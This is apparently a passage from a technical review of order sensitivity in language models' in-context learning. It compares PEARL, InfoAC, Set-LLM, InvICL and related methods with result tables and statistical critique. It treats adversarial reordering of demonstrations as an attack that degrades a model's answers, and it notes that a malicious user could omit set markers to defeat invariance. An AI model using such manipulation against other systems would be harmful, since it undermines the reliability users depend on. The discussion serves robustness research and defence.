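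A well-trained baseline would have left PEARL almost nothing to improve. The model that Garg and colleagues trained performs about as well as least squares at every number of examples they tried. It must therefore be nearly insensitive to order, because any departure from the least-squares prediction, under any ordering, adds to its average error. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, the causal model's predictions barely changed with order on a related task, which also suggests that the baseline was sensitive because it was poorly trained.

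The most likely cause is too little variety in the training data. Chen and colleagues generated 40,000 linear functions and trained for 500,000 steps of 128 prompts, so each function appeared about 1,600 times. Garg and colleagues found that 10,000 functions are enough if the inputs are new each time. When they also fixed the inputs, the model learned something useful from 100,000 distinct prompts but needed a million to come close to its full performance. If the 40,000 functions had fixed inputs, the baseline may have memorized them.

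PEARL would then have had an advantage unrelated to its adversary, because each reordering turns an old prompt into a new one. Random shuffling also does this, with less computation, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on this task, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing hard orderings is better than choosing random ones.

### Llama-3 on tasks outside its training set

The language experiments include a shuffling baseline. Chen and colleagues took 17 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 13 of them, with 150 examples each, or 1,950 in total. They tested it on 100 examples from each of the other four: CommonsenseQA, CurDial, CoLA and TellMeWhy. A model can do well on these four only if its resistance to reordering carries over to new tasks.

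The PEARL paper compares its method with four other ways of fine-tuning. One is ordinary ERM. *Demonstration shuffling* puts the demonstrations in a new random order at each training step, and *instance mixup* averages the loss over several versions of a prompt with different demonstrations. The fourth, InfoAC, is Xiang and colleagues' method for reducing the effect of the causal mask. The table gives ROUGE-L scores with four demonstrations, averaged over the four test tasks. The worst-case scores come from trying all 24 orderings.

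| Training method | Average score | Worst-case score | Gap | Worst-case score as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 51% |
| Demonstration shuffling | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 | 55% |
| Instance mixup | 56.0 | 32.4 | 23.6 | 58% |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 | 56% |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 | 63% |

PEARL has the best average score and the best worst-case score. Chen and colleagues report that its worst-case score is 29.4% higher than ERM's, a gain of 9.0 points. The gap between the average and the worst case shrank from 29.1 points to 23.5, so about four fifths of it remained. About the same proportion remained with two and three demonstrations.

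On CurDial, one of the two tasks on which Chen and colleagues first demonstrated the attack, the worst orderings still lower PEARL's score from 69.2 to 31.3, a loss of 55%, compared with 66% for ERM. PEARL training makes the attack less damaging, but a user who can choose the order can still greatly affect the answers.

Instance mixup leaves almost the same gap as PEARL (23.6 points against 23.5), and a slightly smaller one with three demonstrations (15.5 against 16.2). The main difference is that PEARL scores about seven points higher on average, so much of its worst-case advantage comes from a general improvement in its answers. PEARL compares better in the last column of the table, which measures the loss relative to the average, as the attack success rate does.

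The same is true of the comparison with shuffling. With three demonstrations, PEARL beats shuffling by 7.0 points on average and by 7.2 points in the worst case, so the advantage depends little on the ordering. With four, the differences are 5.4 and 7.8 points. The benefit also varies by task, as these worst-case scores with four demonstrations show.

| Task | ERM | Shuffling | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
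| CommonsenseQA | 38.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| CurDial | 21.3 | 17.6 | 31.3 |
| CoLA | 45.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| TellMeWhy | 17.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

On CoLA, shuffling did as well as PEARL. Even 52.0 is a low score on CoLA, which has only two labels, because a program that always gave the more common label would get at least half the queries right, whatever the order of the examples.

PEARL raised average performance by 3.4 points over ERM, even though training against the worst order could be expected to lower it somewhat. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from hard orderings than from random ones. This is consistent with the image experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, where worst-case training also raised average performance.

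PEARL's 3.4-point gain in the average score could plausibly be due to chance. With 100 queries per task, the difference between two models' four-task scores has a standard error of roughly 3 points if their results are independent, so the gain is only about one standard error. The 9.0-point gain in the worst case is about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference between the two trained models. Testing both models on the same queries should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but we can't tell by how much from the published scores.

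Those standard errors cover only the choice of queries. Training the same model twice can also give different results, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. The difference between ERM and shuffling gives a rough idea of how large this variation might be. Training makes two passes over the data, so shuffling shows the model each prompt in at most two orders, while ERM shows it one order twice. This small change should have little effect, yet shuffling lowered the average CurDial score by 5.6 points with four demonstrations and by 7.3 with three. PEARL's gain over ERM on CurDial with four demonstrations is 6.3 points. Unless repeating an order is unusually helpful, differences of this size on a single task may well be due to chance.

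Two passes are also a weak test of shuffling, because most orderings never appear, but more orderings might not have helped. *Towards Order Fairness* tests fine-tuning on eight random orders of every prompt, using three models and five datasets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the consistency rate in 12 of the 15 combinations but lowered accuracy in 14. The results may not carry over to PEARL's setting, because the experiment tests models on the kind of task they trained on and the reordered copies gave them eight times as many training prompts. Still, the results make it less likely that Chen and colleagues would have closed the gap with PEARL just by shuffling more.

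### Results on other models

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between PEARL and ERM on four more models. The next table gives the results with four demonstrations, including those for Llama-3-8B. Its last column shows how much of the ERM model's gap between average and worst-case performance remains after PEARL training.

| Model | ERM, average | PEARL, average | ERM, worst | PEARL, worst | Worst-case gain, points | Share of gap remaining |
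|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.7 | 68.3 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 6.7 | 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 6.0 | 79% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.9 | 60.5 | 19.9 | 31.6 | 11.7 | 74% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.8 | 66.4 | 33.2 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.7 | 63.1 | 30.6 | 39.6 | 9.0 | 81% |

PEARL improves the worst-case score by 59% on Llama-2-7B and 13% on Mistral-7B, which is 11.7 and 6.7 points. The percentages are further apart than the point gains because Llama-2-7B started from a much lower score. The choice of model also matters more than the training method in these results. Mistral-7B with ordinary fine-tuning has a better worst-case score than any of the Llama models with PEARL.

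The improvement is fairly consistent. Across the four additional models, with two to five demonstrations (two to four for Llama-2-13B), PEARL did better in 47 of 60 worst-case comparisons on individual tasks, did worse in 10, and tied in three. These comparisons are not independent, because the same trained model presumably produced the results for every number of demonstrations. Still, it would be hard to explain this pattern by a single lucky run.

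Four of the ten losses are Gemma-7B's results on CurDial, where PEARL did worse at every number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | ERM, average | PEARL, average | ERM, worst | PEARL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 67.1 | 59.2 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 60.7 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 73.4 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 43.6 |

Training Gemma with PEARL for dialogue of this kind would lower its score on ordinary prompts by about ten points and provide no protection. The average over the tasks doesn't show this, because PEARL did much better than ERM on TellMeWhy and CoLA with the same model. Chen and colleagues do not explain the loss. A second training run would show whether it recurs or was due to chance in the first.

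PEARL also caused smaller losses elsewhere, lowering Llama-2-7B's worst-case score on CurDial from 50.2 to 44.7 and Llama-2-13B's on TellMeWhy from 48.0 to 44.4, both with two demonstrations. With four demonstrations, it lowered Llama-2-13B's average score on CoLA by 4.3 points. PEARL's overall worst-case gains with two demonstrations were only 0.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.2 for Gemma-7B. There is less to gain then because an attacker has only two orderings to choose from.

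PEARL usually beats ordinary fine-tuning on these four models, but none of them has a shuffling baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from training on random orders alone.

### Prompts with up to 64 demonstrations

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with PEARL on prompts with five demonstrations and at most 512 tokens, then tested it on prompts with 8 to 64 demonstrations and up to 8,000 tokens.

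| Demonstrations | ERM, average | PEARL, average | ERM, worst | PEARL, worst | Worst-case gain, points | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 21.3 | 29.7 | 8.4 | 91% |
| 16 | 66.9 | 70.5 | 21.3 | 26.3 | 5.0 | 97% |
| 32 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 7.1 | 91% |
| 64 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 20.6 | 28.2 | 7.6 | 89% |

The gain of "up to 40%" in the abstract refers to the first row, where the worst-case score rises by 8.4 points. The benefit of training on short prompts clearly carries over to long ones, so PEARL takes less compute to train than a method that needs long training prompts. But at 64 demonstrations the average score is about 70 and the worst-case score is only 28, and the true worst case may be lower because the search covered only some of the orderings.

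The overall figures again don't show how much results varied between tasks. With 64 demonstrations, PEARL raised the worst-case score from 27.7 to 38.9 on CurDial and from 38.0 to 46.0 on CommonsenseQA, but only from 8.0 to 8.1 on TellMeWhy. On CoLA the score rose from 8.7 to 19.6, still far below the 50 or more that a model would get by always giving the same answer. If an attacker is expected to control the order, a prompt with few or no demonstrations could be safer than one with 64. Chen and colleagues give no scores for prompts without demonstrations, which would be the natural comparison because they contain nothing to reorder.

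Operators who face no attacker may care more about the average score than the worst case. PEARL averaged 62.9 with two demonstrations, slightly above ERM's 61.8 with eight, and 70.5 with 16, above ERM's 68.1 with 64. Shorter prompts cost less to run, so if the gain in average score replicates, this saving could be a better practical reason to use PEARL than its worst-case score.

### Test samples and independent checks

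Some of the published scores don't fit the stated 100 queries per task. When answers are either right or wrong, a best-case or worst-case score is the share of queries that meet a condition, so with 100 queries it must be a whole percentage. But all 16 best-case scores on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, including 68.8, 73.4 and 70.3, are multiples of 1/64 rounded to one decimal place, which suggests that these tests used 64 queries.

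This would explain why the best-case scores are inconsistent with the two-demonstration averages, which should be halfway between the best and worst scores. For ERM on CurDial, the midpoint is 53.9 but the reported average is 57.9. PEARL's average on CoLA is 71.0, higher than its best-case score of 70.3, which would be impossible if both came from the same queries. The best-case scores almost certainly come from a different sample.

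The best-case results also support PEARL less than Chen and colleagues claim. They write that PEARL's best score beat ERM's on every dataset and at every number of demonstrations, but it did so in only 14 of the 16 comparisons. On TellMeWhy, PEARL's best score was lower with three demonstrations, at 66.9 against 70.3, and marginally lower with four.

The tests on the other four models seem to have been smaller still. All 60 of their worst-case scores on CommonsenseQA and CoLA are even numbers, as they would be with 50 queries, where each correct answer adds 2 points. With 100 queries, about half should be odd. The two CoLA scores at 64 demonstrations, 8.7 and 19.6, match 4 and 9 correct answers out of 46. If those counts are right, PEARL appeared to double the score because the model answered five more queries correctly. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 queries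 and 5 points with 100.

A few results also suggest that some searches were incomplete. Llama-2-7B's worst-case score with ERM rises from 19.9 with four demonstrations to 25.8 with five, even though the number of orderings grows from 24 to 120. The fifth demonstration could have made the model more stable, but trying only some of the 120 orderings could also have raised the score. Chen and colleagues say they searched exhaustively for the main Llama-3 results but do not say so for the other models.

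The main finding holds despite these irregularities. With four demonstrations, all five models have a better worst-case score with PEARL than with ERM, even when the task on which PEARL helped each model most is left out. Without that task, the gain is 10.4 points on Llama-2-7B and 7.2 on Llama-3-8B, but only about 4 on each of the other three models. The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

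There is little independent evidence of how well PEARL works. Chen and colleagues published it at ICLR 2025, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, and their code is public, but there appears to be no published replication. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) compares its own training method with several other remedies for order sensitivity, but not with PEARL.

The largest model tested has 13 billion weights, so how much PEARL would help a leading commercial system is unknown. The most useful next test would be to train one of the tested models several times each with PEARL, shuffling and ERM, then evaluate every method on the same orderings with a few hundred queries per task. This would be fairly inexpensive.

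## Counteracting the causal mask through training or architecture

PEARL keeps the causal mask and trains a model on demonstration orders that make the model fail. Other methods address the mask itself, which makes a demonstration's representation depend on its position. Some train the model to remove this dependence, and others replace the mask so that the order of the demonstrations can't affect the answer.

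In 2024, Xiang and colleagues argued against the causal mask by comparing causal models with *prefix* models, in which all prompt tokens can attend to one another and the mask applies only to the answer. They gave seven models ten demonstrations per query, in 20 random orders. In the table, the partial correct ratio is the share of queries with a correct majority vote that the model still gets wrong in at least one order. The worst-case score covers the 20 sampled orders.

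| Model | Type | Partial correct ratio, SST-5 | Worst-case score, SST-5 | Partial correct ratio, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Prefix | 0.191 | 39.6% | 0.100 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prefix | 0.067 | 34.0% | 0.111 |
| Flan-UL2 | Prefix | 0.101 | 49.4% | 0.098 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Causal | 0.557 | 21.7% | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Causal | 0.584 | 20.1% | 0.195 |
| Vicuna-7B | Causal | 0.449 | 27.2% | 0.247 |
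| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 0.541 | 23.0% | 0.183 |

The contrast between Flan-T5-XXL (0.067) and Llama-2-13B-chat (0.584) is the most striking, but it exaggerates the difference because Flan-T5-XXL's majority vote was right on only 36.4% of the queries. The prefix models still clearly lead on the worst-case score, and their ratios on MMLU are about half as high.

The two groups also differ in training data and overall design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask. Among the prefix models, the ratio on SST-5 varies almost threefold, which must have a cause other than the mask. A cleaner test would change only the mask in one model.

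### InfoAC: aligning a demonstration's representations

Xiang and colleagues decided against replacing the causal mask because they expected that a model would need a lot of training data to adjust, and that its performance would drop sharply without any. Their method, InfoAC (Information-Augmented and Consistency-Enhanced fine-tuning), keeps the mask and trains the model to represent a demonstration in much the same way wherever it appears in the prompt.

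InfoAC trains the model to make a demonstration's representation in first place match its representation in last place, where its tokens can attend to every other demonstration. The targets come from a frozen copy of the original model, so they don't shift during training.

Each training batch has one query and ten demonstrations in eight different orders, each of which starts with a different demonstration. The frozen copy processes the same eight orders in reverse, which puts each of those eight demonstrations last once. Let $h_t$ be the last-layer representation of token t in the model being trained, $r_t$ the target for that token, and $\bar h_t$ a copy of $h_t$ that the training program treats as a constant. The contrastive loss is

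$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\log \sum_t \frac{e^{\cos(h_t,\, r_t)}}{e^{\cos(h_t,\, r_t)} + e^{\cos(h_t,\, \bar h_t)}}$$

The sum covers the tokens of those eight demonstrations in all eight orders, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. (Xiang and colleagues also divide each exponential by a temperature, but as they write the formula it cancels out.)

The loss is meant to pull each representation towards its target and push it away from its current position. As written, only the pull has any effect, because a vector's similarity to its own copy is always 1, the maximum, where the gradient is zero.

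A second loss acts on the query. Let $z_i$ be the hidden state of the prompt's last token under ordering i, from which the model calculates the first token of its answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these states over the m = 8 orderings. The consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(1 - \cos(z_i, \bar z)\big)$$

InfoAC uses LoRA to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ with λ = 1. Neither loss involves the correct answer to the query. This makes training data easier to obtain, but it also means InfoAC rewards agreement equally, whether the answer is right or wrong.

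Xiang and colleagues write that the training lets a token access information from later tokens despite the mask. That can't be literally true. When A comes first, its representation depends only on the instruction and A's own text, whatever the weights are, so it can't include anything specific to B or C. The weights can absorb whatever the last-place representations have in common across the training prompts, such as the task's set of labels. These representations should have plenty in common, because all the training prompts for a task draw their demonstrations from the same pool of 100.

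On SST-5, the contrastive loss alone lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's partial correct ratio from 0.566 to 0.271, and adding the consistency loss lowered it further to 0.159. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly, from 0.501 to 0.518. The worst-case score over the sampled orders therefore doubled, from about 22% to 44%. These are averages over three runs with different pools, and the 0.159 ratio had a standard deviation of 0.004.

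The model trained with ten demonstrations also did better with other numbers of them.

| Demonstrations | Ratio before | Ratio after | Worst-case score before | Worst-case score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.155 | 22% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.566 | 0.159 | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 0.592 | 0.224 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.643 | 0.385 | 18% | 32% |

The benefit shrinks with longer prompts but is still 14 points at 50 demonstrations. Drawing the test demonstrations from a different pool of SST-5 examples made no difference.

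### Why InfoAC did worse in PEARL's comparison

Chen and colleagues found far less benefit when they compared InfoAC with ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) on Llama-3-8B. InfoAC's worst-case score was 1.8 points lower with two demonstrations, 1.2 points higher with three and 2.4 points higher with four. Its average score was 1.1 to 1.6 points lower in all three cases.

Neither the choice of measure nor the number of demonstrations explains the disagreement. InfoAC's gain on SST-5 is over 20 points when converted to a worst-case score, and the gain was just as large with four demonstrations. The results for individual tasks are more informative, so the next table gives each task's change in worst-case score from ERM to InfoAC.

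| Demonstrations | CommonsenseQA | CoLA | CurDial | TellMeWhy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.0 | +3.5 | −7.0 | −4.7 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +3.8 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +6.0 | +5.2 | −2.3 | −0.5 |

InfoAC improved results in all six comparisons on the two tasks with short, fixed answers and worsened them in all six on the two tasks that require free text. Most of the differences are individually small enough to be chance, but the pattern fits the design of the consistency loss, which aligns only the hidden state that produces the first token of the answer. That token usually determines the whole answer when the answer is a label, but a line of dialogue continues for many more tokens, which the loss does nothing to keep consistent.

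Xiang and colleagues tested InfoAC on two arithmetic tasks in which the model writes a number, as well as on classification, so Chen and colleagues' description of it as restricted to classification is slightly too strong. On one of the arithmetic tasks, predicting the next term of a sequence, Llama-2-7B-chat's partial correct ratio fell from 0.379 to 0.174. InfoAC seems to be limited by the length of the answer.

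Even on short answers, InfoAC gains only 2 to 6 points in PEARL's comparison. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues tested on tasks absent from training, whereas Xiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset. If InfoAC works by building the common features of a task's demonstrations into the weights, most of what it learns is useless on a new task. Xiang and colleagues also measured the improvement over a chat model with no further training, while Chen and colleagues measured it over a model already fine-tuned on few-shot prompts. InfoAC therefore looks useful for an operator who runs one classification task and can train on it, but there is little evidence that it makes a model robust in general.

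### Set-LLM: attention that ignores order

A model can also be *permutation-invariant*, meaning it is designed to give the same output for every order. An early attempt, *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023), gave every input the same position encoding in small transformers that learn simple numerical functions. This made them less dependent on order and more accurate when the test data differed from the training data. The method suits tasks in which each input is a single vector of numbers. A sentence loses much of its word order if all its words share the same position encoding, so text needs a more selective method.

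*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both the token positions and the attention mask of an existing language model. The experiments reorder multiple-choice options, but the method applies to any part of a prompt that the user marks as a set, including few-shot examples.

Set-LLM gives every demonstration the same starting position. If an instruction takes up positions 0 to 9, an ordinary prompt might put the first demonstration at positions 10 to 21 and the second at 22 to 33. Set-LLM starts both at position 10. The numbering still preserves the order of words within each demonstration, but it doesn't show which demonstration came first.

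The new mask stops demonstrations from attending to one another. For tokens i and j of the prompt,

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in different elements of the same set} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that token i can attend to token j. All other attention within the prompt is open in both directions, as in a prefix model.

Shared positions alone would not be enough. When two reviews of equal length are labelled "positive" and "negative", the two labels have the same position number. If all tokens could attend to one another, swapping the labels would leave the same tokens at the same positions, so the model would give the same answer even though each review now had the opposite label. The mask prevents this by letting each label attend to its own review but not to the other.

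When a demonstration moves, its tokens keep their position numbers and can attend to the same tokens as before, so their attention scores and the weighted sums that form their new vectors don't change. The query attends to the same collection of vectors in every order, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This holds at every layer, so the model's answer doesn't change either.

In the simplified example with one-token demonstrations and even attention, A's vector after one layer is (a + q)/2 wherever A stands, and the query's is (a + b + c + q)/4. After the second layer, the query's vector is

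$$\frac{3a + 3b + 3c + 7q}{16}$$

in all six orders. Under the causal mask, A's share of that vector was 52% in one order and 15% in another.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but had to run them with 32-bit ones to make the guarantee hold in practice. They then observed no inconsistencies. The higher precision slows the model and doubles the memory its weights occupy, which qualifies their claim that Set-LLM adds no runtime overhead.

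A model trained with a causal mask needs further training to work with the new one. Egressy and Stühmer used LoRA to fine-tune each model separately for each dataset, which took one to four hours on a single NVIDIA H200 processor. So adapting to a different mask takes much less training than Xiang and colleagues feared. The table shows how each change affected Gemma 2B. "Worst" is the share of questions the model answers correctly for every order of the options.

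| Attention within the prompt | Positions | ARC-Challenge, average | ARC-Challenge, worst | CommonsenseQA, average | CommonsenseQA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.20% | 23.72% | 78.31% | 69.62% |
| Causal | None | 35.70% | 14.76% | 68.49% | 57.33% |
| Full | Ordinary | 57.62% | 27.47% | 78.98% | 71.01% |
| Full | None | 32.08% | 32.08% | 49.14% | 49.14% |
| Full | Shared | 51.28% | 51.28% | 77.31% | 77.31% |
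| Set mask | Shared | 57.76% | 57.76% | 79.93% | 79.93% |

With both changes, Gemma 2B scored slightly higher on average than the ordinary model, and its score did not drop under the worst order. The ordinary model's drop on CommonsenseQA is probably larger than the table shows, because Egressy and Stühmer tried only 24 of the 120 possible orders of the five answer options.

This experiment also tests the mask more cleanly, by switching Gemma 2B from causal to full attention while keeping ordinary positions. The gap between average and worst-case performance on ARC-Challenge narrowed only from 31.5 points to 30.2. For answer options, removing the causal mask therefore helps very little as long as the positions still encode their order.

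The same held for larger models. Across four datasets and five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Set-LLM beat ordinary fine-tuning under the worst order in all 20 combinations and on average across orders in 18. Every model in these runs was first trained on about 10,000 general instruction examples. With Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, this extra step raised Set-LLM's accuracy from 57.76% to 65.02% but the ordinary model's average only from 55.20% to 56.32%, presumably because Set-LLM had more to relearn. When the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases.

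Egressy and Stühmer also mention tasks with several documents in the abstract of the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. There appears to be no published test of Set-LLM on reordered demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning for set-based prompting

Set-based prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes similar changes to attention and positions without any training. It guarantees the same answer in every order, but the model has never processed prompts of this kind and may answer them worse.

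Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tried to recover the lost accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and its chat version on about 12,000 MMLU questions, with the answer options formatted as a set, and compared two loss functions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, raises the probability of the correct option. The alternative is a margin loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - \max_i n_i)\big)$$

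Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, $n_i$ is the same quantity for wrong option i, and m is the margin. The loss is zero when p exceeds the largest $n_i$ by at least m. Otherwise, minimizing it raises p and lowers the largest $n_i$.

Training with the margin loss improved accuracy on set-formatted prompts, but training with cross-entropy reduced it. The improvement appeared on MMLU and also on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which were absent from training. Practice on multiple-choice questions can't explain the improvement, because models trained with the margin loss on ordinary prompts did less well when Brown and McIlroy tested them on set-formatted ones.

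After margin training, both models did better on set-formatted CommonsenseQA questions than they had originally done on ordinary prompts, even when the original models got credit for a right answer in either of two orders. This compares fine-tuned models with models that weren't fine-tuned, so it doesn't rule out that the set format lowers accuracy. Egressy and Stühmer's comparison is better evidence on that point because both of their models had the same training.

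The models kept their general language ability. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 12.66 to 12.76, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The chat version's perplexity fell from 17.04 to 15.36, and Brown and McIlroy suggest that the training may have undone some of its instruction tuning.

### InvICL: letting demonstrations inform one another

In Set-LLM, a demonstration's representation can't draw directly on the other demonstrations. This may matter little for answer options but more for demonstrations, which can help explain one another. For example, a review labelled "neutral" makes it clearer what "positive" means in the next one. In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a model called InvICL to keep this benefit.

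If the mask between demonstrations has to treat them all alike, only three masks are possible: each demonstration attends to all of them, only to itself, or only to the others.

They also require that a demonstration's own label never influence the model's prediction of that label. An ordinary causal model can learn from every demonstration in a training prompt by predicting each label from the text before it. If demonstrations attend to one another in both directions, demonstration A's label can reach demonstration B in one layer and return to A in the next, so the model could copy the label instead of predicting it. The only choice that avoids this is to have each demonstration attend only to itself, but then no demonstration can inform another.

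InvICL gets around the problem by putting the demonstrations into the prompt twice. Write $\bar h_i$ for the representation of demonstration i in the first copy, $h_i$ for its representation in the second copy and $h_q$ for the query's. Each layer f updates them from the previous layer's values:

$$\bar h_i \leftarrow f(\bar h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow f\big(h_i, \{\bar h_j\}_{j \ne i}\big), \qquad h_q \leftarrow f\big(h_q, \{h_1, \dots, h_n\}\big)$$

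The input contains two copies of each demonstration. The model processes each first copy alone. Each second copy attends to the first copies of all the other demonstrations but not to its own, so its own label can't leak back to it. The query attends only to the second copies. As in Set-LLM, every demonstration starts at the same position number, and the output is invariant to their order for the same reason.

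Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million weights, on prompts with eight demonstrations. They used 142 language tasks, split into training and test tasks in seven different ways. The table shows the average scores over the seven splits.

| Method | All test tasks | Test tasks from new subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Full attention between demonstrations | 39.4 | 40.1 |
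| Demonstrations processed separately (best of three methods) | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

InvICL's lead of half a point over the causal model on all tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead of 4.8 points on new subject areas is more convincing, but two of the seven splits supply over 70% of it. That lead also shrank on larger models, to 0.6 points on GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) and 1.9 on Pythia (2.8 billion). The results do support the claim that InvICL removes the effect of order without lowering average accuracy.

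The rule against leaking labels probably doesn't explain why InvICL beat full attention here, because the fine-tuning scored only the answer to the query and so didn't reward copying a demonstration's label. Repeating the demonstrations doesn't explain much either. On one split, doubling the prompt raised the causal model's score from 43.4 to 43.8, while InvICL scored 45.1.

On the same split, Fang and colleagues measured how often a random reordering changed the model's prediction.

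| Model | Score | Predictions changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, ordinary positions | 43.4 | 25% |
| Causal mask, shared positions | 38.4 | 30% |
| InvICL mask, ordinary positions | 44.8 | 10% |
| InvICL mask, shared positions | 45.1 | 0% |

In the experiment with demonstrations, replacing the mask removed more than half of the sensitivity to order, while changing only the positions slightly increased it. This supports Xiang and colleagues' diagnosis much better than the Gemma experiment on answer options does. The two experiments used different models, masks and measures, so they can't establish how much of the effect the mask causes in general. In both, the effect disappeared only when the mask and the positions were both changed.

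InvICL repeats the demonstrations, which lengthens the input and adds computation. Causal attention between n demonstrations and a query involves n²/2 + 3n/2 + 1 pairs, and InvICL's involves n² + 2n + 1, which for eight demonstrations is 81 instead of 45. Fang and colleagues measured almost the same running time for both, about 22 milliseconds, and 14% more memory when the input doubled from 512 to 1,024 tokens, but they used a small model with short prompts. With long prompts, the extra computation should become noticeable, and only about half as many demonstrations fit into the model's maximum input length.

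### Guaranteed invariance compared with trained robustness

For an invariant model, the worst-case score equals the average score. With four demonstrations, PEARL's worst-case score on Llama-3-8B was 23.5 points below its average, so an invariant model could average 23 points less than PEARL on the same tasks and still beat it under the worst order. The published losses from invariance are far smaller than that once a model has had some fine-tuning. However, nobody appears to have tested PEARL and an invariant model on the same reordered demonstrations, and Set-LLM's results are all for multiple-choice questions, so the loss of accuracy on longer answers is unknown.

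Training alone may not be able to guarantee that order has no effect. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer made only of attention layers can't learn to put shuffled examples back into a standard order, which would cancel the effect of the shuffling, even when its input describes how they were shuffled. Restoring the order requires moving some example from a later position to an earlier one, and the mask blocks this. The proof doesn't rule out other routes to invariance, and the causal model in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* came very close to invariance on numerical data. But a trained model's robustness is known only for the orders and tasks on which it has been tested.

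The guarantee holds only if the parts of the prompt that form a set are marked. McIlroy-Young and colleagues use three special markers, one to open the set, one between its elements and one to close it. If a prompt contains no marked set, Set-LLM processes it as one continuous text with ordinary positions, and order matters again. A malicious user who can write the whole prompt could leave out the markers, so a provider would have to insert them itself or accept demonstrations only through a separate field. PEARL and InfoAC need no markers and give every prompt the same imperfect protection.

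Invariant models are also harder to deploy. PEARL and InfoAC change only a model's weights, so the result runs on standard software, whereas McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each family of models. With a causal mask, a provider using a shared prompt template can process the demonstrations once and reuse the stored result for every query. Set-LLM has to process them again for each query because its demonstrations also attend to the query. InvICL avoids this because its demonstrations never attend to the query.

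Invariance is harmful when order carries information, as in a series of temperature readings, or helps the model, as in Chung and colleagues' smoothly ordered solutions. The user can leave such material unmarked, or write the order into the text by adding a date or number to each item. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from the answer options in one dataset because numbering would have reintroduced the order.

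Real prompts often mix material whose order matters with material whose order doesn't. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why invariant models without fine-tuning have had limited success on practical tasks involving lists. The other is that these models receive unfamiliar position numbers, which fine-tuning can address. Models trained with PEARL or InfoAC can still use order in principle, but training them to give the same answer in every order could weaken that ability. Neither method was tested on a task in which the order of the demonstrations matters.

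## Rewarding answers that stay correct in every order

Training can make a model's answers more consistent across orderings but less accurate. *Towards Order Fairness* shows this with position-aware fine-tuning (PAFT), which trains the model on eight random orders of every prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3.2-3B had a consistency rate of 56.78% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 58.00% after PAFT. Its accuracy was 22.85% after SFT and 14.36% after PAFT. Its overconfidence rate was 37.56% after SFT and 46.87% after PAFT, so the PAFT model settled more often on one particular wrong answer. Overconfidence was higher with PAFT in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets.

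The paper's explanation is that PAFT treats each order as a separate example and never penalizes the model for changing its answer between orders. But the same is true of SFT, and PAFT's loss does reward the right answer in every order.

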